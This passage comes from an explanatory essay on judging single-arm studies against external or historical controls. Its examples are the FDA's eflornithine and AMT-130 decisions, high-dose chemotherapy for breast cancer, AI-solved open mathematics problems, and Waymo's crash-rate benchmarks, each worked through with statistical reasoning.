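If 35% of the treated children and 70% of the controls lived in poverty, the corrected hazard ratio would be 0.48 × 1.63 / 1.315, or about 0.59. Even a factor that doubled the hazard and was present in every control but no treated child would raise the ratio only to 0.96.

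These calculations start from the best estimate and ignore chance. The tipping point is stricter because it depends on the confidence interval. The upper limit is 0.85, so a correction of 18% brings it to 1. The 24% correction in the poverty scenario moves the interval to 0.33 to 1.05. The FDA gave an interval of 0.53 to 0.67 for that scenario. This is much narrower than the uncorrected interval, so it cannot include the uncertainty from having only 14 events in the treated group.

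The same formula gives the tipping points for a factor that 20% of the treated children have:

| Effect of the factor on the hazard | Share of controls needed to bring the estimate to 1 | Share of controls needed to bring the upper limit to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | Impossible | 41% |
| Triples it | 96% | 32% |
| Multiplies it by five | 69% | 28% |

A hidden difference between the groups would have to be extreme to account for the whole estimated effect, but a moderate one could shrink the effect enough that chance might explain the rest. The FDA also reported E-values of 2.7 to 3.6 for event-free survival. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away the effect. For the estimated hazard ratio of 0.48, the usual formula, R + √(R(R − 1)) with R = 1/0.48, gives 3.6. For the upper confidence limit of 0.85,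 it gives only 1.6. Both methods consider one hidden factor at a time, and the FDA acknowledged that it did not know the combined effect of several.

### The advisers' vote

On 4 October 2023 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 6 that the company had shown that eflornithine improves event-free survival. According to Targeted Oncology, the agency's statistician told the meeting that the FDA had never relied on a single externally controlled trial as the main evidence for a cancer drug.

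The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) record the reasons for the votes on each side. Members who voted yes cited the unusual quality of the control group, the stability of the results and the laboratory evidence. In one experiment, eflornithine in the drinking water had prevented tumours in about 84% of mice bred to develop neuroblastoma. Some of these members were unsure whether "sufficient evidence" meant the legal standard for approval, and left that to the FDA. Members who voted no doubted that a design so open to confounding could prove that a drug works.

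Many members worried about the precedent, and they disagreed about whether a randomised trial was still possible. ANZCHOG (2024), a group of children's cancer specialists in Australia and New Zealand, summarises the FDA's reasons for thinking it was not: there were few patients, the trial might take about eight years, and families assigned to go without the drug might refuse or drop out. The FDA conceded that a randomised trial might have been feasible at the start. The difficulty came partly from running a single-arm study first and publishing the results.

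### Why this control group was persuasive

The FDA warns in its guidance on external controls that in many situations they are unlikely to show credibly that a drug works, however rare the disease. Eflornithine's effect was not as dramatic as the guidelines usually require. The FDA accepted the comparison mainly because the two groups were so similar. Few companies can find a control group like this one, which came from a large, carefully run trial in which nearly all the treated children had also taken part. The agency also had the records of individual patients.

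Study 3(b) also contained a weaker comparison. It enrolled 35 children in remission after a relapse or after treatment for resistant disease, and 46% of them were event-free two years later, against a historical rate of 10%. The apparent effect was far larger than in the main group, but the 10% came from patients whom a single hospital had enrolled between 1991 and 2002. In a more recent trial of a new drug combination for relapsed or resistant disease, about 40% of patients were free of progression at two years. Those patients were not an exact match either, and the FDA concluded that the 46% was difficult to interpret.

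Regulators elsewhere disagreed about the main comparison. Norgine's *Swissmedic approves IFINWIL® (eflornithine) for children diagnosed with high-risk neuroblastoma (HRNB)* (2025) reports that Switzerland approved eflornithine in July 2025, after Israel and Australia. Ten days after that announcement, Norgine, which sells the drug outside the United States, withdrew its European Union application, saying it needed more time to answer questions. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Ifinwil (eflornithine)* (2025), the agency's provisional view was that the data could not demonstrate effectiveness, because of the study's design and uncertainties about its conduct and results. The agency also had concerns about manufacturing.

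### The dispute over AMT-130

A similar method has met with more doubt in testing AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Surgeons deliver the therapy directly into the brain. Its developer, uniQure (2026), compares treated patients after three years with matched people from Enroll-HD, a registry that tracks how the disease naturally progresses. In late 2025 the FDA questioned whether that comparison could support an application.

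The match is weaker than in neuroblastoma. The two original studies initially gave the higher dose to only 17 patients. Doctors track the disease partly by rating movement and daily function. Hope can influence these ratings, and people in the registry had no operation to raise their hopes. In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) point out that observational data may lack placebo effects and that surgery can produce unusual ones. They work for Unlearn.AI, which develops models as an alternative to such controls. The American study did include ten patients who had a sham operation, but four of them received the real treatment after about a year.

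In June 2026 the FDA reversed itself and said the three-year analysis would be acceptable for an accelerated approval application (Boggs, *Flexibility restored?*). The change followed the departure of two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad. Some analysts took the change as a sign of more flexible leadership (Bell, 2026, *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*). UniQure applied in September.

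Later that month the therapy missed its main endpoint at four years, and the company's shares fell 41% in a day, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA still accepted the application for priority review on 2 November, and HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* gives a target decision date of 1 May 2027. As of early November, the confirmatory trial had not enrolled a patient.

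## High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer: a historical comparison that misled

In the 1980s and 1990s, single-arm studies suggested that very high doses of chemotherapy worked far better against breast cancer than ordinary doses. Doctors had given the treatment to more than 20,000 American women by the end of the 1990s, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (Mayer, 2005). Randomised trials then found that it did little or nothing to lengthen patients' lives.

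The doses were two to ten times the standard ones, enough to destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors therefore took marrow, or stem cells from the blood, before the chemotherapy and put them back afterwards. The idea was reasonable because earlier studies had found that higher doses shrank more tumours, and the same procedure was already standard care for some leukaemias and lymphomas.

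### The 1993 study

*High-Dose Chemotherapy and Autologous Bone Marrow Support as Consolidation After Standard-Dose Adjuvant* (Peters, Ross and colleagues, 1993) reports a leading study, run at Duke University, of women whose cancer had reached ten or more lymph nodes under the arm but had not visibly spread further. Most such women relapsed within five years on standard treatment. The Duke patients had four cycles of standard chemotherapy, then the high doses. After 2.5 years, 72% of the 85 women were alive without a relapse (95% confidence interval 56% to 82%). In three earlier trials of conventional chemotherapy, the figure for similar women was 38% to 52%. The treatment killed ten of the 85.

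The researchers took some care over the comparison. They selected women aged 56 or younger with at least ten affected nodes from the three earlier trials, which a national network of hospitals had run over the previous 17 years. They excluded anyone who had relapsed in the first four months, which guards against immortal time bias. From the latest trial, they included only women who had received the same standard chemotherapy as their own patients. They wrote that the treatment needed a randomised trial, and one was already under way.

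However, the tipping point is only about 4 points, the gap between the lower end of the confidence interval (56%) and the best of the three earlier results. The three sets of controls differed from one another by as much as 14 points, even though none of those women had received a transplant.

### What the randomised trials found

*Trials Show No Advantage For ABMT In Breast Cancer; Should Insurers Pay* (The Cancer Letter, 1999) reported early results from five randomised trials, which the American Society of Clinical Oncology released in April 1999. Four showed no survival advantage for high-dose chemotherapy. One of them was Peters's own trial of 783 women with ten or more affected nodes, which compared high doses with intermediate doses of the same drugs.

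Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues published the largest of the five trials in metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant organs) in 2000. They gave 553 women standard chemotherapy. Tumours shrank in 310, and the researchers randomly assigned 199 of these women to high-dose treatment or to more chemotherapy at ordinary doses. After three years, 32% of the high-dose group and 38% of the others were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

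Only one of the five trials showed a clear benefit, a South African trial by Werner Bezwoda of 154 women with high-risk disease, according to California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER*. American auditors visited his hospital in early 2000 and found that the records did not match what he had presented. Bezwoda then admitted that he had given the control group a different treatment from the one he had reported. A second audit discredited his earlier trial in metastatic cancer, published in 1995, which was the first randomised trial to support the treatment for advanced disease, according to CancerNetwork's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent* (the year in the headline is a misprint).

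*High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011) later combined the individual records of 866 women from six randomised trials. Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, a gap of about seven weeks. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.02), so a small benefit remains possible. High doses delayed tumour growth from a median of 8.3 months to 11.0 months. A companion analysis of 15 trials in women without distant spread also found no significant survival gain.

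### Fitter patients

Women needed good results on heart and lung tests to enter the Duke study, because the treatment was hard on the body. The researchers matched the controls on age and the number of affected nodes, but not on these tests. A woman with a weak heart or poor lungs could therefore be among the controls but not among the treated patients.

The group of 85 also left out 11 women who had qualified for the transplant but never had it, six of them because an insurer refused to pay. The researchers lost track of one, and six of the other ten relapsed. If all six relapses came within 2.5 years, including these ten women would lower the 72% to about 69%, so leaving them out made the treatment look only slightly better.

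Selection could distort the comparison more in metastatic cancer, where some single-arm studies gave high doses only to women whose tumours had already shrunk on standard chemotherapy. In Stadtmauer's trial, 44% of enrolled women did not reach that point. Leaving them out of the treated group but not the controls would make even a useless treatment look effective. Stadtmauer avoided this by randomising only women who had responded.

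Imbalances of this kind are common in other fields too. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) covers 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks. At least one characteristic that affects the outcome differed significantly between the groups in 14% of the papers with properly concealed randomisation and 58% of those with non-randomised controls.

### Stage migration

Doctors sort cancers into stages by how far they have spread, and better scans can raise the survival rate in every stage without helping anyone. Suppose that 200 women have breast cancer. Old tests find distant spread in 100 of them, of whom 10 will be alive in five years. The tests miss small distant deposits in 20 of the other 100. Of those 20 women, 6 will be alive in five years, as will 60 of the remaining 80.

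A new scanner then finds the hidden deposits, and doctors move the 20 women to the worse stage. Treatment stays the same.

| | Survival with old tests | Survival with new scans |
|---|---|---|
| No distant spread found | 66 of 100 (66%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Distant spread found | 10 of 100 (10%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| All women | 76 of 200 (38%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |

The 20 women who move have a worse outlook than the group they leave and a better one than the group they join, so both averages rise. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) named this effect after a comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states. The researchers compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival in each of the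 three main stages, but they had also received many new kinds of scan. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms instead, which new scans could not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival.

Matching on stage cannot correct this, because the same stage describes different patients in the two periods. In this example, a single-arm trial of a useless treatment would report 75% survival if it accepted only women whose new scans showed no distant spread. The old survival rate was 66%, so the treatment would seem to save nine women in every hundred.

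The Duke study was open to the same error. Before treatment, every woman needed clear CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, a clear bone scan, and clear marrow samples from both sides of the body. The researchers did not require these tests for the controls, and the oldest of the control trials dated from the 1970s, when CT scanning was new.

Stage migration would have its largest possible effect if every woman with hidden spread relapsed within 2.5 years. In that case, if a share h of the women have hidden spread and all of them are excluded because of the scans, the event-free rate rises from r to r / (1 − h). To explain the whole result, h would have to be 28% to raise the rate from 52% to 72%, or 47% to raise it from 38% to 72%. Those are large shares, so stage migration probably explains only part of the gap.

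### Better care, and a different treatment

Care also changed over the 17 years that the control trials covered. The Duke researchers added radiotherapy to the chest wall and nearby lymph nodes after the cancer came back near the site of surgery in three of the first nine women. None of the controls from two of the earlier trials had received it, and few from the third are known to have. Radiotherapy reduces this kind of relapse, so it may account for some of the apparent benefit of high-dose chemotherapy.

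Peters's randomised trial gives the best indication that the error lay in the historical figures, which were too low for women like those given high doses. According to CancerNetwork, Peters told a conference in 2001 that the high-dose group had done as well as the patients in his pilot studies, but that the control group had done better than patients in earlier trials of standard doses. The trial cannot show how much of that difference came from selection, scans or better care. Its controls also received intermediate rather than standard doses, which may have helped them.

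In metastatic cancer, the evidence points more towards selection. Berry and colleagues describe a 2002 comparison of 635 women given standard doses in four old trials with 441 similar women from a transplant registry. The women on standard doses survived about as long as the controls in the later randomised trials, so ordinary care had apparently not changed much. But the transplant patients did somewhat better after four and five years than women given high doses in randomised trials. The overall result was still close to that of the randomised trials, so a careful historical comparison could come near the right answer in this disease.

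### How far historical controls usually miss

Historical controls have also made other treatments look better than they did in randomised trials. In *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982), Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared 56 historically controlled trials with 50 randomised trials of the same six treatments. The new treatment came out better in 44 of the historically controlled trials (79%), but in only 10 of the randomised trials (20%). Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, but historical controls generally did worse than randomised ones. Adjusting for known differences between patients, where possible, changed little.

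These counts do not give the size of the error, and small randomised trials can miss real benefits, which would exaggerate the contrast. Colditz, Miller and Mosteller (1989), in *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy*, found less difference between designs. In 113 reports from 1980, new treatments had a similar average advantage across most designs, but they looked significantly better in non-randomised trials that assigned patients to treatments in sequence. However, those reports covered many different treatments, whereas Sacks and colleagues compared results for the same treatments.

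Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, measured the error directly for children's cancers. Before a randomised trial starts, its planners predict how the control group will do, usually from past results, to calculate how many patients they need. A single-arm study would probably have used the same figure as its historical control. Children did better than predicted in 34 of the 47 control groups and worse in 12. On average they did 3.8 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0). The median advantage of the new treatments was 2.0 points over the actual controls, but would have been 6.5 points over the predictions.

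Individual errors were much larger than the average error, ranging from 23 points in one direction to 34 in the other. The prediction was wrong by at least ten points in 18 of the 47 groups. The confidence interval implies that the errors had a standard deviation of about 11 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 4 or 5 in a control group of typical size, roughly 110 children. Subtracting four points from every historical comparison would correct the average but leave most of the variation.

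The predictions made no adjustment for differences between patients, and newer studies that do adjust have had mixed results:

- In Hodgkin lymphoma, *Constructing an External Control Arm Using the French REALYSA Cohort* describes a close match. After weighting, 191 patients from ordinary care did about as well as 410 trial patients on the same treatment, with a hazard ratio of 0.98. The interval of 0.59 to 1.62 still allows for a sizeable error.
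- In a leukaemia trial, 23% of the randomised controls were alive after two years, against 18% of matched patients from ordinary care, according to *Feasibility of a prospective real-time monitoring system capturing real-world data*. Only 13% of those on the experimental treatment were alive, so it looked ten points worse than its own controls but five points worse than the outside patients. With groups this small, chance could account for the discrepancy.
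- *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a meta-analysis from 2026, covers 106 pairs in which researchers used observational data to imitate a randomised trial. The estimates agreed in 69% of pairs, and the two methods fully agreed on statistical significance in only 50%. Many of these comparisons are not historical, so they test adjustment more than drift over time.

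A typical historical comparison in these cancer studies therefore favours the new treatment by about four or five points, and an error of ten points is not unusual. An average error would have been about enough to cast doubt on the Duke treatment's advantage over the best of its three control groups.

### Why belief in the treatment made randomisation hard

The number of breast cancer patients receiving the treatment rose from about 522 in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994, according to *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Only about 5% of patients were in randomised trials. Hospitals could make a good profit from the treatment, and they did not need FDA approval to offer it because it was a procedure rather than a new drug.

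Insurers might have slowed the treatment's spread by paying for it only in trials. GAO interviewed officials at 12 insurers, and none regarded the treatment as proven. All 12 covered it anyway, and only one required patients to join a trial. Nine mentioned the threat of lawsuits. In 1993 a California jury had awarded $89 million against an insurer that refused to pay for the treatment for a woman who later died. By mid-1995 at least seven states had passed laws on coverage.

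Women who believed that the transplant was their best chance had little reason to risk assignment to ordinary chemotherapy, much as some software developers now refuse to take part in studies that might require them to work without AI. Conflicting information from doctors also made the choice harder. The consent form for a trial described a grim prognosis and stated that there was no evidence transplants worked better than standard treatment, while outside a trial an enthusiastic doctor might tell the same woman that a transplant could save her life. Testing Treatments' *The Struggle for Unbiased Evidence* (2016) reprints this account from two journalists, who add that enrolling about 1,000 women in two studies took seven years instead of the three that researchers had expected.

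Doctors who believed the early results also faced an ethical problem. In the 1970s, Peto and Pike argued in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that a doctor convinced of a new treatment's merit cannot ethically randomise patients, and must use historical controls to persuade sceptical colleagues to run a trial. The historical comparisons for high-dose chemotherapy persuaded so many doctors and patients that the trials struggled to recruit. Mayer, a patient advocate who lost two friends after transplants, also blames campaigners who won wide access to the treatment. The National Breast Cancer Coalition refused to join them, and many people saw the coalition as uncaring.

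By the mid-1990s, two of the three main American trials were enrolling women at about half the planned rate, and a fourth trial had closed for lack of patients. The three main trials needed about 2,000 women in total. If half were to receive transplants, that would be about 1,000 women, roughly as many as had the treatment in three months of 1994.

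## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Claims about these results resemble claims from a single-arm trial, with mathematicians' long record of failed attempts as the historical control.

### Three results

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model found ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI also asked outside mathematicians to examine it. In June, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI,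 used ChatGPT to translate the full proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

By July, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a map computes a point's new coordinates using polynomials, and its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant (roughly, it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere), then another polynomial map can undo it. The map in the counterexample meets these conditions but sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Anyone can confirm this with algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

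The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to his statement, he steered the work towards a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then overtook him and supplied much of the technical argument, including parts of the subject in which he has little mastery.

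He published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They had run several independent checking programs, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

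### An objective endpoint

Whether a proof passes a proof checker is an even more objective endpoint than tumour shrinkage. Two people who run the same checker on the same proof get the same answer, whereas the FDA and the maker of dordaviprone disagreed about three of 14 tumour responses.

A computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to decide whether that statement means the same thing as the original problem. Rute (2025), writing on a Lean discussion forum, warned that an AI-written proof may rely on added axioms, or on contradictory assumptions from which anything can be proved.

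On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together less than 5% of the release. Errors would have to be far more common to change the overall picture.

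### How many solutions would people have found anyway?

Unlike a patient's recovery, a proof usually comes with a record of who or what produced it, so there is little doubt that AI contributed to these three results. The history of human attempts is useful for estimating how soon people would have solved the problems without AI. If the rate without AI is close to zero, even a few successes are strong evidence that AI made a difference, just as a few shrinking tumours are strong evidence for a drug when such tumours do not shrink untreated.

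Take an invented list of 100 open problems, each with a 1% chance per year of a human solution. The expected number of human solutions in a month is

100 × 0.01 / 12 ≈ 0.08

Suppose an AI company works on the list for a month and solves five problems. If the problems are independent, the probability that people would have solved five or more in that month is about 1 in 35 million. Even if each problem's yearly chance of being solved by people were 10%, the probability would be about 1 in 640. At 30%, it would be roughly 1 in 9, and five solutions would no longer be very surprising.

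The record of a single problem gives only a rough idea of its yearly chance of being solved. A problem with a constant 3.7% chance each year would still have a 5% chance of staying open for 80 years. The long time that the unit distance conjecture stayed open is therefore compatible with any yearly chance from zero to about 4%.

A large collection of problems gives a better estimate of the average rate at which they are solved. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing every problem that Erdős posed. His website lists 1,217, of which 652 remain unsolved, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the problems had been open for 50 years on average, solving about 1.2% of the remaining problems each year would leave that many unsolved. The 1% in the example is therefore a reasonable guess for problems of this kind, although AI solved some of the problems counted as solved.

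### Neglected problems and problems already solved

The average hides large differences. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy once someone made a modest effort, while others became central to whole fields. This makes "open for 50 years" an ambiguous description. A problem's yearly chance of solution is roughly

chance that someone seriously tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

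Two lists of 100 problems can have the same historical solve rate for different reasons. On the first, mathematicians work hard on every problem every year and have a 1% yearly chance of solving each. On the second, each problem has a 2% chance of getting a serious attempt in a given year, and half of such attempts succeed. Both lists have a 1% yearly solve rate, and an AI system that solved five problems from either in a month would far exceed it. But experts who seriously tried all 100 problems on the second list would solve about 50, ten times as many as the AI system.

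Unlike tumours, which do not shrink because more doctors examine them, open problems can be solved because more experts work on them. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to improve slightly on the best known solutions to 23 problems. He acknowledged that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

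Mathematicians had written many papers on the unit distance conjecture but had made little progress. But if most of them believed Erdős was right, few would have spent years trying to prove him wrong, so a counterexample may have been easier to find than eight decades of failure suggest. The model used known tools, although apparently in a new setting. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician OpenAI consulted, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can try all the known methods and persist for longer than people without getting overwhelmed. That is a real advantage, but some of it may come from the amount of effort rather than its quality.

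Some "open" problems turn out to have published solutions. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but counting its results as new mathematics is like enrolling patients who have already recovered. In the earlier example, if three of the five solutions were already in the literature, the probability that people would have matched the AI's new results in a month rises from 1 in 35 million for five solutions to about 1 in 300 for two.

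An AI system that checks each step in Lean had solved nine Erdős problems by May 2026, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Soon afterwards, an unreleased OpenAI model settled Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

### Attention raises the human rate

A historical rate also goes out of date when people take a new interest in a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress on it with Alpöge, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* recounts. They were building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. The chance that someone outside OpenAI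 would solve the problem that autumn was clearly far higher than the problem's long history suggested.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, more than 900 pages long, and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, AI will have brought the solution forward by much less than the 167 years the problem had been open would suggest.

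AI results also change what mathematicians can do next. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Alpöge's timeline for his own proof begins on the day of that release. When mathematicians build on AI results, those who don't use AI themselves are no longer an untreated group, and their later progress overstates what would have happened without AI.

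### Missing denominators

Companies usually announce which problems their systems solved, but much less often say how many the systems attempted. In summer 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there had been failures on other major problems. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate the success rate, which would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems and 1% if it had tried 1,000.

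The October release was more informative. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on attempted problems, and Leech and colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000.

| Set of problems | Tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 improved, 36 matched, 8 worse than the best known |
| First Proof pilot, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 proofs probably correct |
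| OpenAI release, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Results on 372, of which about 234 fully solved |

The headline figure of 372 therefore corresponds to a success rate of about 9%, or 6% for full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse, and a success rate means little without a description of the problems.

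Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each successful result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. The company paid for about eleven attempts per result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

Repeated attempts at the same problem can also inflate a success rate. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof, a test whose research problems are fixed in advance, so the number of problems is clear. OpenAI attempted all ten in the pilot. Experts later judged one of its confident answers wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. For some problems, people selected the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to submit. A system that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts.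 The organisers tightened the protocol for the next round.

It is harder to accuse a company of picking a problem to suit its system when the problem is the Riemann hypothesis. AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance for decades. That answers the worry about choosing among problems, but there were still failed attempts. Anthropic reported that Claude failed when a staff member asked it to try the hypothesis in August, although it raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

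Forecasts made before the proof give a rough measure of how surprising it was. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected one around 2035. But these forecasts allowed for help from AI, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate for humans working without it.

### What one solution establishes

A valid proof shows that the system, as used, can solve the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the system includes Alpöge's expertise, Claude, the computing budget and OpenAI's October result. The proof does not show how much each contributed. Comparing it with the failed August attempt helps little, because OpenAI's result appeared in between, and the model and the human guidance may also have changed. One success still refutes the claim that AI systems cannot contribute to mathematics at this level.

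Solving an open problem does not show how often an AI system would succeed on other problems, or whether it would beat mathematicians given the same time and money. To estimate its success rate, researchers would have to fix a list of problems in advance and report every attempt. A comparison with mathematicians requires a concurrent control group. A problem is no longer open once it has been solved, but researchers could randomly assign half of a long list of problems to the AI system and half to mathematicians with an equal budget.

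Such a trial would need many problems and a lot of expert time if the difference in success rates were small. Each group would need about 430 problems to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 5% one with the usual 80% power, and Bloom's list of unsolved problems is too short for that. At three months of expert work per problem, the human group would need over a hundred years of working time. Distinguishing 30% from 5% would take only about 35 problems per group and about nine years of working time for the human group.

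## Driverless taxis: crash rates against human benchmarks

Governments keep records that show roughly how far people drive and how often they crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses these records to judge the safety of its cars. Its safety research is a single-arm study because a computer drives every mile. The external control is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

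By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
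| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events, and that the human rate is known exactly. They therefore leave out the main uncertainty, whether human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes.

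The method comes from a series of journal papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes at intersections against 404 expected. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

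### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its taxis have driven few miles.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a taxi hits another car, Waymo records one crashed taxi and only the taxi's miles, so the second figure is the right comparison. The first would make any driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

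Taxis also spend much of their time in busy districts, where everyone crashes more. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed an adjustment for this. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and calculates

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in the cell) × (human crash rate in the cell)

The earlier hospital example used the same method to weight mild and severe cases. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that, on data up to July 2024, the weighting raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The researchers also found that crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

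The last correction is for crashes not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

The choice of corrections noticeably changes the result for injury crashes. The figures below assume that weighting by location still raises the benchmark by 29%.

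| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| With both corrections | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without weighting by location | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

Both corrections are reasonable and both favor Waymo, but removing them only lowers the reduction from 82% to 66%. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, with an upper confidence limit of 0.78. The benchmark would have to be almost five times too high before the confidence interval for the reduction reached zero. Few of the medical comparisons with historical controls had a margin nearly that large.

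### Matching the definition of a crash

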